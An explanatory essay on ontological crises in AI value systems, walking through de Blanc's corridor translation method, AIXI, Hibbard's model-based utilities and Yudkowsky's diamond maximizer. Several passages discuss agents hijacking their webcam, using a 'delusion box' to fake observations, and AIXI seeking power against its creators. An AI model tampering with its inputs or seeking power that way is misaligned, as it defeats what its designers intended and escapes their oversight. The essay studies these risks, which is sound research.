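# Ontological crises and concept extrapolation: carrying values into a new world model, and whether progress can be measured

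## Goals that depend on a picture of the world

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to things that its picture of the world no longer contains. Peter de Blanc described the problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), but people face it too. A believer who loses faith in God, for example, has to work out which of the old commandments still bind, and why. Concept extrapolation, a term the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses, is the broader task of extending a concept from the setting where it got its meaning to one where the old definition no longer works. The concept may be scientific, like mass, or something people care about, like person. AI researchers are interested in these problems because a machine that learns will revise its picture of the world, and its designers want it to keep doing what they built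 it to do.

De Blanc's opening example is a machine somewhat like a thermostat. Its programmers have taught it classical physics, in which matter consists of atoms that move about like tiny balls, and its goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature in that physics depends on how fast the atoms move, so the programmers can write the goal as a calculation: average the energy of motion of the atoms in the region, and score the result by its distance from the target. Then the machine learns quantum mechanics. Atoms are not basic items in the new theory, and the machine's new model may not mention them at all. The calculation needs a list of atoms and their speeds, and there is no longer such a list. The machine now predicts the room better than it did before, and has no way to tell which of the predicted futures is a good one. (A household thermostat never has this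 trouble, because it has no physics to revise.)

Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they moved from classical to quantum mechanics, but a machine making the same move has to choose which definition to keep. In quantum mechanics, the atoms of a solid at absolute zero still have some energy of motion. A machine that carried over "average energy of motion" would therefore rate that solid as warmer than a machine that carried over "the reading on which a thermometer settles". The programmers had no reason to specify which they meant, because the two always agree in classical physics.

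### Terms

De Blanc uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions, and its ontology is the set of objects, properties and states in that model. (This sense of "ontology" comes from computer science; philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A utility function assigns each possible state a number that measures how good the state is according to the agent's goal.

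An ontological crisis can be stated formally. Let *O*₀ be the set of states in an agent's old ontology. The agent's utility function *U* assigns a real number to each member of *O*₀ and to nothing else. The agent then comes to believe that another ontology, *O*₁, describes its surroundings more accurately, so its predictions now concern members of *O*₁, for which *U* is undefined. De Blanc's remedy is to build a function that maps new states to old ones, so that *U* can be applied again.

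The idea of a world model fits existing machines better than the idea of a utility function does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) ties the ability to reach many new goals to having learned a model of the environment, and cites an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model. The same paper notes that one can fit a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that picks its actions at random, so being able to describe an agent with a utility function shows little about what is inside it. Programmers do not write a table of utilities into a neural network. De Blanc's setting, with an explicit *U* over an explicit list of states, is an idealisation that makes the problem easy to see.

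A situation is out of distribution for a system when it is unlike the cases in the system's training. This differs from an ontological crisis, though the two overlap. An agent can revise its model of physics while its surroundings stay the same, or enter unfamiliar surroundings without revising its model. Armstrong proposed in 2016 that the two are the same underlying problem, since in both the agent has learned to rely on regular features of its environment that are now missing. For trained systems, the out-of-distribution version is the one researchers can observe today. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and then observed them in over 250 environments outside their training. Unintended goals are common in such settings, and nobody yet has a principled account of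 which goal a given training history will produce.

### Four kinds of change

In the master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu objected that writers had treated several problems of very unequal difficulty as one. Pärnpuu sorted them mainly by what an agent would need to cope with them. They can also be sorted into four kinds by what has happened to the thing the agent values.

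The mildest change to a world model is a finer description of the same things. For example, an agent that wants carbon learns that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons and some neutrons with electrons around it. What it valued still exists, and its old statements about carbon atoms have counterparts in the new vocabulary. Philosophers of science call a rule that pairs old terms with new ones a bridge law, and Pärnpuu regards the translation as straightforward where one exists. But one old term may pair with several new ones. Pain in a human and pain in a chimpanzee may rest on different physical states, so an agent that wants to reduce pain and now models the world in terms of neurons needs several pairings and some way of knowing when it has them all.

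When a description is corrected, the things it described are still there, but the old model was wrong about them. De Blanc's example is a corridor that the agent thinks has four positions but actually has five. Another example is mass after special relativity, which comes up in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. In the corridor, almost everything the agent believed survives the correction. Pärnpuu places the cases that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had in mind at the other extreme. In those cases, two theories account for the same observations with concepts that have no logical relation to each other, and no bridge law is available. The quantum thermostat lies somewhere between, because it is partly a correction and partly a finer description.

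A machine may also discover that the thing it values does not exist. Pärnpuu imagines a machine told to find the writer's sister, when the writer has no sister. Another machine in the thesis, built by a medieval engineer, has the goal of eradicating witches and measures its success by the level of disease. Because disease is real, it can replace witches as the target, whereas the machine looking for the sister has no substitute target.

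People can disagree about whether a new theory shows that something doesn't exist or only describes it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports a distinction that Steven Savitt drew in 1974 between "conservative" theory change, which reduces the old thing to something in the new theory, and "radical" theory change, which eliminates it. Philosophers of mind have argued over whether neuroscience will reduce or eliminate everyday notions such as belief. Suppose an agent has the goal of relieving pain and acquires a complete theory of the brain. From the same data, it might conclude either that pains are certain brain states, in which case it still has pains to relieve, or that there never were any pains, in which case it can stop.

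In the remaining case, the agent's model may be entirely right, but the agent encounters a new kind of thing that the old concept never covered. AXRP's example is a picture classifier that can recognize hot dogs and is shown a novel combination of sausage and bread. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Ontology identification* has a better example, an imaginary machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Once the machine knows about neutrons, it can tell ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two more neutrons. Further measurement won't settle whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond, because the machine already knows all the relevant physics. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about it a great deal. We can know which brain structures and abilities chimpanzees have and still not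 know the answer.

Carbon-14 shows how one kind of change leads to another. Describing carbon in finer detail looked harmless, but it revealed the isotopes, and any new definition of carbon has to include or exclude carbon-14. Yudkowsky concludes more generally that redefining a goal in terms of smaller parts decides a question of value. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities also decides whether chimpanzees count as persons, perhaps without noticing. This seems right, and it limits what a purely formal method of translation could do.

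### The escape through the agent's own inputs

An obvious way to avoid this problem is to define the goal only in terms of the agent's own inputs, so that no discovery about the world can undermine it. A camera feeding the agent produces the same kind of numbers whether the world consists of atoms or of quantum fields.

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far in response to its actions, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents this as a definition of rational behaviour, not a practical algorithm. *From AGI to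 ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence, and notes that neither the agent nor the measure is computable. AIXI constantly replaces its hypotheses but never has an ontological crisis, because its goal is to maximise reward and every hypothesis is a program that outputs rewards.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The signal also depends on an external apparatus that the agent may try to manipulate. In Yudkowsky's example, AIXI has the goal of seeing diamonds, and it can arrange for something to take over its webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

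A goal about the world doesn't reduce to a goal about inputs, even though every agent learns about the world through its inputs. The two kinds of goal can lead agents to rank the same plans differently. An agent with the goal of making diamonds uses its model to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. It gives a plan to tamper with the webcam a score of zero, because it predicts that the plan would produce no diamonds. An agent whose goal is a webcam picture of diamonds would give the same plan the highest possible score, even if it had identical cameras and beliefs.

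More recent work has extended AIXI beyond reward, but the difficulty remains. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They therefore replace the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, any of which a user might specify. But these functions still evaluate only the agent's history of actions and percepts. A designer who wanted diamonds would have to specify which histories are good evidence of diamonds, and that evidence is again only a proxy if the agent can fake it. To value the diamonds themselves, a utility function would have to identify them inside the agent's hypotheses. Yudkowsky argues that there is no general rule for doing this with AIXI, because a hypothesis can be any program that predicts the inputs.

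De Blanc's argument shows that a goal over inputs stays well defined when the world model changes because it is no longer about what the designers wanted. The argument does not prove that every such goal goes wrong, and De Blanc concedes that people and other animals are driven partly by something like reward.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

The agent with the webcam can work out that its makers wanted crystals and would be appalled by the pictures, because AIXI is defined to predict as well as any agent could. That knowledge affects its choice of action only by helping it predict what they will do next.

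Knowing how people would extend a value to a new case is different from having a goal that follows the extension. An accountant may know exactly how the tax office would classify a novel asset and still enter it under another heading, while an honest accountant may have no idea how to classify it. In a machine, the first kind of failure calls for a change in what drives its behaviour, and the second calls for better understanding. Confusing the two leads to bad inferences from tests. A system that correctly answers questions about carbon-14 or chimpanzees has shown that it knows the extension, but not that its goal follows it. A system that does the wrong thing in a new environment has failed in one of these ways, and its behaviour alone may not reveal which.

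### A small problem to practise on

Some of the interest in ontological crises comes from people who worry mainly about other problems. Wei Dai argues in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of what the future might contain. Dai also describes philosophy as the way people cope with situations outside their training. They sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused, and reason about it, whereas a machine learning system extrapolates more or less at random. ("At random" may be too strong, since Brown and Young describe salient features as driving the behaviour, though regular behaviour can still be wrong.) On Dai's view, an agent that must decide what its goal means in a new ontology is doing some philosophy.

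The problem is attractive because it can be studied in small cases. De Blanc wrote the corridor as a handful of small matrices and ran a program on it, which nobody can do with the problem of free will. People also have no ready-made method to give an AI. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai suggests that we mostly leave our everyday ontology and values as they are and add a few rules for when to use the new physics. Progress on a small case might therefore teach us something about how questions like free will get answered at all.

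We might also learn less from easy examples than it seems. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that most people can see fairly easily how they would want the crisis in the usual examples to be resolved, and offers a case about ethics and relativity in which the author cannot. A method that does well on the easy examples may only have reproduced what its designer already thought, so three questions need an answer in every case.

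In *Extension & Universality* (2015), Sarah Constantin proposes one criterion for the right extension. A change of ontology is acceptable if it leads to the same best choices when projected back onto the old ontology. The example is a statistical model whose goal is to minimise the sum of squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces the errors is an improvement by the old model's standard, but adding the variable and also changing the standard may not be. The criterion works well for finer descriptions and mild corrections. It does not help with carbon-14, because projecting the new isotope onto the old concept already requires deciding whether it is carbon.

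Yudkowsky considers having a machine ask its programmers when it is unsure what its goal refers to. He points out that "programmer" is also a term in the machine's ontology, so it might be equally unsure whom to ask. It is also unclear which human verdict the machine should seek. Pärnpuu notes that a machine built a few centuries ago to follow ordinary usage of "person" would in many places have left out slaves. A machine that followed some idealised version of the concept instead might produce a world that nobody now alive would recognise as what they wanted.

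If the machine stops working after its goal is extended, the failure is easy to spot. In a 2011 typology that Pärnpuu reprints, Armstrong rated a goal so scrambled that the machine cannot influence it as a low danger. He gave the highest rating to a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change difficult to detect. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but they are a reason not to count only bizarre behaviour as failure. They are also a reason to decide which answers are wrong before anyone sees what the machine does and finds a way to describe it as a reasonable reading of the goal.

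## The corridor example: de Blanc's method for translating a utility function

De Blanc tested a method for translating goals using the example of a corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. Before giving any results, de Blanc says that the agent should now aim for the right end of the longer corridor, or perhaps the cell next to it, and that he would find any other answer counterintuitive.

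In practice, de Blanc expected an agent to spread its belief over many ontologies. A programmer would write one ontology and its utility function by hand, and a program would translate that function to all the other ontologies before anyone switched the agent on. The corridor example uses only two, the old ontology *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁.

### A corridor written as matrices

The method works on finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends only on the model's current state. Both the move and the reading can involve chance.

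Two kinds of matrix specify the model. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, with one column for each state the agent might start from. Each column lists the probabilities of ending up in each state. The output matrix *A* also has one column per state, which lists the probabilities of each sensor reading.

The agent has two actions, left and right, and three possible readings, left end, right end, and neither. If it moves into an end wall, it stays where it is. The model is deterministic, so every number in the matrices is 0 or 1. The second and third columns of *A*₀ are identical because both inner cells look the same to the agent. The five-cell model has three identical columns for the same reason.

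### What counts as a good translation

De Blanc's translation map *φ*, from new states to old ones, may be uncertain. It assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, so *φ* is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one. The agent scores a new state by averaging the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. The new utility function is therefore *U*∘*φ*, which means "apply *φ*, then *U*".

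De Blanc sets three requirements for *φ*. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic (one is a relabelled copy of the other), *φ* should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, *φ* should come close to such a pairing. Only the last requirement has much practical use, since no agent needs to replace its model with a copy. De Blanc expects it to apply because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other. That is plausible for a corridor that turns out to be one cell longer, but much less plausible for the thermostat that learns quantum mechanics.

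De Blanc borrows bisimulation from computer science to measure how close two models are. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, so that someone who sees only their outputs cannot tell them apart. The two corridors are not bisimilar, because moving right three times from the left end gives the right-end reading only in the four-cell corridor. De Blanc therefore looks for the maps between them that come closest to a bisimulation.

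This takes a second map, from old states to new, which the paper calls *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. If we translate a new state into old terms with *φ*, make the move with *T*₀ˣ, and translate the result back with *φ*⁻¹, the outcome should be close to what *T*₁ˣ gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, starting from an old state and making the move with *T*₁ˣ. The sensor readings should agree too, so *A*₀*φ* should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁*φ*⁻¹ close to *A*₀.

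"Close" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If the true probabilities are *pᵢ* and the approximate ones are *qᵢ*, the divergence is

Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*).

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. De Blanc computes it for each column of a matrix and adds up the results, writing *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) for the total when *P* is the true matrix. The best pair of maps is the one that minimises

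Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ *φ*⁻¹*T*₀ˣ*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ *φT*₁ˣ*φ*⁻¹) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*φ*⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the two sensor terms, and the sizes then don't match. The version here follows the paper's prose.)

A reader in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the paper uses this measure, since it gives a different number when the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc specifies which distribution counts as the true one but does not argue for the measure. The choice matters because an infinite penalty for ruling out a real outcome favours maps that spread probability over more outcomes. Adding up the columns also weights every state equally, including states the agent will never visit.

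### The translation that came out

De Blanc's program used hill-climbing. It started from random matrices and kept making small changes that lowered the total. Different runs stopped at different local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one may exist elsewhere. This is the *φ* from the best of ten runs:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
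|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one, and each new cell beside an end maps to the old cell beside that end. The new middle cell maps almost equally to old cells 2 and 3. This makes some sense because it is two steps from the right end, as old cell 2 was, and two steps from the left end, as old cell 3 was.

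The original goal gives old cell 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0. Multiplying by *φ* gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor, as de Blanc wanted. But this goal was easy to carry over because the right end has a unique sensor reading. An agent told to get that reading would have gone to the same place without any translation.

A goal in an inner cell is a harder test. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). The translated utilities are (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the extra cell is worth about half as much as the target. The agent can't stand still in an inner cell, because both of its actions are moves. In the old corridor, the best it could do was to be on target every other step, and it made no difference whether it stepped off to the left or to the right. In the new corridor, it will prefer to step right,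 because moving between cells 2 and 3 averages about 0.75 per step, while moving between cells 1 and 2 averages 0.5.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the programmers wanted from the second cell. They may have cared about being one step from the left end, in which case new cell 3 should be worth nothing. If they cared about being two steps from the right end, new cell 3 should have the full value and new cell 2 none. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant. An agent that thought the two readings equally likely would value each cell at 0.5, but the paper's *φ* gives cell 2 a value of 1 and cell 3 a value of 0.503, so the translation is not a fair compromise between them.

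Something similar happens to a goal that comes in degrees. Utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, rising towards the right, become roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The order is preserved, but the steps are no longer equal, so a programmer who wanted each step to the right to add the same utility would have to correct the values.

### Checking a prediction by hand

A good *φ* should let the old model predict the new corridor. An agent that moves right from the new middle cell will certainly arrive in new cell 4. *φ* maps the agent's starting position to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. The old model then moves the agent one cell to the right, to old cell 3 or old cell 4. *φ*⁻¹ translates the result back to the new corridor. It maps old cell 4 to new cell 5, and it maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283.

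So the probability of the correct cell is 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36. The right end gets about 0.50, which makes the most likely prediction wrong, and the remaining 0.14 goes to the cell the agent has just left. The result is worse for a move to the right from new cell 2, where the middle cell, the correct destination, gets 0.28 and cell 4 gets 0.72. Because the old corridor is one step too short, some predictions must be wrong. The prediction for a step from cell 4 to the right end is exactly right.

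De Blanc observes that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. That is a fair description of the old cells, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. (In the printed product *φφ*⁻¹, the first number in the third column should be about 0.001. The printed value, 0.137, makes the column add up to 1.136.) The new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. No choice of maps could have kept all five cells distinct when translating them through a four-cell model. An agent that used this method would need a way to notice when even the best available map is poor, and the paper doesn't set a threshold.

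### Where structure runs out

The requirement that labels should not matter can lead de Blanc's method to reverse an agent's preferences. Suppose a lamp in a sealed box is either red or green, and the agent can switch its colour from outside but cannot see it. The agent's model has two states, and swapping the names "red" and "green" leaves every matrix unchanged. If the agent then gets a new model that is identical to the old one, a *φ* that pairs new red with old green scores just as well as one that pairs red with red, and it meets all of de Blanc's requirements. An agent that wanted the lamp to be red may therefore end up wanting it green, depending on where the hill-climbing started.

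Real models are seldom this symmetrical, and a single sensor that could tell the colours apart would resolve the ambiguity. But people also care about things their sensors can't detect, and then the matrices alone don't contain enough information to translate the goal.

De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc, says that it covers only one class of ontologies, and admits that the computation becomes intractable for large ones. The agent must keep the same sensors and motors throughout. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes for others to work out. The time-step gap matters even when the new model only describes the same corridor more finely. Suppose the agent learns that each of its four cells is really two half-cells, and that a single action moves it by one half-cell. One old move now corresponds to two new ones, but the formula compares them one for one.

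Another reader in the forum thread thought the whole approach "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc may not have disagreed by much, since the paper says it hopes to open the subject and not to close it. (Research on natural latents later asked when a translation between two agents' concepts must exist at all.)

Reinforcement learning researchers have taken approximate bisimulation a good deal further. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between a state *s* in one model and a state *s*′ in another:

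*d*(*s*, *s*′) = maxₐ { |*R*₁(*s*, *a*) − *R*₂(*s*′, *a*)| + *γW*(*P*₁, *P*₂) }.

The first part is the difference in reward for taking the same action *a* in both states. In the second part, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of the next states, and *W* is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. The work of moving a unit of probability between two states is again equal to the distance *d* between them. The discount factor *γ*, which is below 1, makes later differences count for less. Tao and colleagues prove that the highest total future rewards achievable from *s* and *s*′ differ by at most the distance *d* between those states. They also bound how much an agent can lose by applying a policy learned in the old model to the new one.

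De Blanc's method has no guarantee of this kind. But the guarantee requires a reward function for both models, and an agent in an ontological crisis has one only for the old model. The rewards can't be left out, because nothing else in that formula distinguishes one state from another, so every distance would be zero. De Blanc's formula uses sensor readings to distinguish states.

### Matching a description

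In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard attaches goals to models without translating anything. He was mainly worried about agents that deceive themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and had argued that an agent seeking reward would choose to use it. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's contents. The designer cannot know what the learned model will look like, so the goal has to start as a description, and the agent looks for whatever in its model fits.

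The paper gives an example with three on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent's goal is to set a switch to match "the environment variable that is not observed". The variables normally cycle through seven configurations. Two on/off variables can have only four configurations, so the agent infers a third variable and defines its goal in terms of that one. At each step there is a 1% chance that the cycle breaks, so the agent has to keep watching the two visible variables to know the state of the hidden one. Using the delusion box would prevent the agent from seeing them, and Hibbard proves that it will not use the box.

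The description could also have failed to match a single variable, since there might have been no unobserved variable, or several. Hibbard says the agent then either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. If designers know nothing about the environment, they can't write a goal of this kind. Hibbard is more hopeful about the physical world, and expects designers to know enough to write descriptions that can be matched, such as one that identifies a man called John Smith and his state of health. The paper assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not explain how it would work, although matching is much of the difficulty of an ontological crisis.

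In the corridor, "the cell where you get the right-end reading" matches new cell 5 directly. "One step from the left end" matches new cell 2, "two steps from the right end" matches new cell 3, and "the second of four cells" matches no cell. The match, which de Blanc's *φ* determines by arithmetic, now depends on the designer's wording. That is an improvement if the designer foresaw the ambiguity, but a designer who believed in four cells would have had no reason to prefer one wording to another.

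### Can the agent leave its ontology at all?

A commenter on Armstrong's October 2011 typology of crises raised a more basic objection. The post appears in the *ontological crisis* collection on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early debate took place. De Blanc's agent replaces one ontology with another. If its designers instead wrote its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function in a single ontology, every hypothesis the agent could consider would belong to that ontology. New evidence would move probability among those hypotheses but could not add one from outside, so the utility function would always apply and no crisis of de Blanc's kind would occur.

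This is correct for such agents. What happens next depends on how rich the prior is. If the prior contains only the four-cell corridor, an agent that starts at the left end, moves right three times and still gets the "neither" reading has seen something it considered impossible, and its rules for updating beliefs don't determine what it should believe next. The commenter expected an agent with too narrow a prior to become more and more confused.

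With a richer prior, the agent can describe the new facts in its old vocabulary. A corridor of five cells behaves exactly like a corridor of four in which one inner cell takes two moves to cross. If the agent decides that cell 2 is the slow one, both halves of it count as "the second cell", and the utilities for the five real positions are (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). If it decides that cell 3 is slow, they are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Both descriptions predict every observation equally well, so the value of the extra cell depends on which one has the higher prior probability. The agent has still translated its utility function, but it has done so by choosing a hypothesis, which its designers are less likely to notice. The commenter similarly conceded that a utility function that still applies may no longer correspond to the world in the way its designers intended.

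Pärnpuu reports a more extreme possibility that Yudkowsky raised. A machine that values arrangements of atoms might respond to evidence of smaller particles by concluding that the world is still made of atoms and that something is feeding it an illusion. It would then work for the benefit of other possible worlds in which its atoms are real.

The essay *What’s a good ontology?* (2015) suggests that an agent treat a change of ontology like any other action, using its present concepts to predict the consequences and its present values to judge them. This seems workable when the new concept combines or generalises old ones, which is the case the essay addresses. It works less well in the corridor example, because an agent that is certain there are four cells will predict that a map with a fifth can only mislead it, and will reject the change.

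De Blanc's closing remarks point to a way of combining the two pictures. De Blanc separates an agent's uncertainty about which model is right from its uncertainty about which state the world is in, but suggests that one might drop the distinction. The agent would then have a single large model, with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to extend them to the rest. Its ontology would never change, but it would still have to work out what the fifth cell is worth.

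## The coin-collecting robot and the diamond maker: goals about things that are not fundamental

The two corridors in de Blanc's example had nearly the same layout, so most of the new cells had an obvious counterpart among the old ones. In 2012, Wei Dai described a case where this is not true. A robot's job is to collect spare change around its owner's house. The basic items in its world model are everyday objects, which follow simple high-school physics, and people and pets, which follow a rudimentary psychology. Its utility function takes a list of these objects, with properties such as shape and colour, and returns a number. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The new model contains no such list, so the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

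The coins are still in the house. The new model describes the same things in more detail, and in principle it contains enough information to locate every coin. But the robot has no rule for telling which particles make up a coin. Its owner never wrote one, because coins were basic items in the old model.

### People and particle physics

Dai thinks people are in much the same position as the robot. Our everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic. In such a model, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person, and our values depend on these labels, which particle physics doesn't have. Selfishness raises a similar problem. A person can be selfish just by treating the object marked "self" differently from the others in the model. A machine whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of itself. An exact copy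 would fit that description too, so the machine would have to decide whether the copy counted as itself.

People keep their everyday ontology and add rules for consulting physics. For example, a doctor may use chemistry to predict what morphine will do, then go back to thinking about a patient who is in less pain. Dai calls this clever because we get better predictions without having to decide which patterns of particles constitute pain or ourselves.

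Some of Dai's readers saw no crisis. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms didn't make them any harder to eat. Another asked for an example of a serious moral problem of this kind that people face today. Dai offered the questions of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain, but neither troubled the reader. But Dai's main claim was that most people don't have to face the problem yet and eventually will.

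The difficulty would come with minds that people can copy or merge. Suppose minds can run on computers, and a voter makes a thousand copies of herself the night before an election. We can use physics to find out how many computers are running and how similar their states are. But to apply "one person, one vote", someone has to decide whether she is now one person or 1,001. If two voters merge, someone has to decide whether they still have two votes. Our present method depends on translating physical descriptions back into the old vocabulary, which has no settled way to describe these cases.

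### A machine that makes diamonds

Yudkowsky's diamond machine faces the same problem with a much simpler goal. The Arbital page *Diamond maximizer* defines the goal exactly. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, as measured by a clock moving with each atom.

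This definition includes carbon-14. It also counts lonsdaleite as diamond, a rarer mineral in which every carbon atom has four carbon neighbours but the layers stack differently. The example is useful partly because few people would mind. If we can't specify a machine that makes diamonds, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle. The problem also allows the machine unlimited computing power. In the easiest version, its computer is sealed off from the physics of the world and there are no other agents like it. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is then ontology identification, which means keeping a goal attached to the same things in the world while the machine's representation of them changes.

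A technical tutorial on LessWrong distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. First, the programmers may not know what the world is made of. They can say that carbon has six protons, but protons turned out to consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has thought of. Second, the programmers may know what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the machine's model, which to them is a mass of numbers. They could show the machine graphite and a diamond through its webcam and see which numbers change. But if the machine then reorganises its model to save computing time, they will have to start again. According to the tutorial, such a reorganisation will probably happen long before the machine discovers any new physics.

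Yudkowsky describes a variant of AIXI to show what can go wrong when the physics changes. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and every hypothesis it can consider is a simulated universe of classical atoms. The simulation records each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. The programmers also supply a rule for predicting webcam data from simulated light.

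Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum effects that no simple universe of classical atoms can explain. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. This is the illusion hypothesis that Pärnpuu reported, and it's unclear how the diamond maker would act on it.

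Allowing the machine to consider other kinds of universe doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Let *A* be the hypotheses that contain basic carbon atoms and *N* the rest. The utility function finds no carbon in *N*, so it returns the same number *c* for every outcome there. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

*P*(*A*) × E[*U* | *A*, *a*] + *P*(*N*) × *c*.

The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the machine's choice. Even if the machine assigns *A* a probability of one in a trillion, it will choose as though *A* were certain. This is arguably worse than the robot's crash, because the owner would at least notice a crash.

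### Finding carbon again

A sensible machine that learned nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and would count those instead. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding, and wrote that nobody had a candidate formula for it. De Blanc had published one for small finite models, but it requires writing out both models in full. Programmers who already know about nuclei could write the six-proton rule themselves, but the hard part is writing a method that also works for discoveries they can't foresee.

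The machine could match a description, as Hibbard's agent does. It might search each new model for things made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. This would find carbon-12 but miss carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron and makes up about 1% of natural carbon. It would find nothing if the next theory didn't divide atoms into countable parts.

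The programmers could instead define diamonds as the causes of a set of diamond pictures. But the causes of a picture also include the light that reached the camera, the geological pressure that formed the stone, and the laws of physics. The tutorial suggests that several sets of labelled pictures together might single out the stone, but it doesn't specify which sets.

A third proposal is to give the machine a world model with several levels. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. Its goal could refer to diamond as hard sparkly stuff at one level, and links to other levels would show what that stuff is made of according to the latest physics. Dai's robot would have kept working if the prankster had added particle physics underneath its everyday model instead of replacing it. People already do something close to this, and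 the proposal would presumably fail in the same cases they do, such as the thousand copies of a voter. Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody knew how to do probability theory with such models, even with unlimited computing power.

A commenter on Arbital objected that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to try to write the goal by hand. They argued that if a machine learned from experience what "programmer" means, the same learning process could work out what it means under new physics. The commenter reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised much the same objection. The objection is a serious one today because developers train their systems and don't write out a list of atoms. But a learning process that has only seen ordinary cases will still give some answer about strange ones, and the objection doesn't show that the answer will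 be what people wanted. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

### Using the process that makes the map

One of Dai's readers argued that human values never become undefined, because people judge what is on their mental map, and the world produces that map through their senses and brain. If *m* is the process that turns the world into the map and *v* is the judgement, then *v*∘*m* assigns values to states of the world. It has the same form as de Blanc's *U*∘*φ*, but nobody has to search for *m*, because the brain already carries it out.

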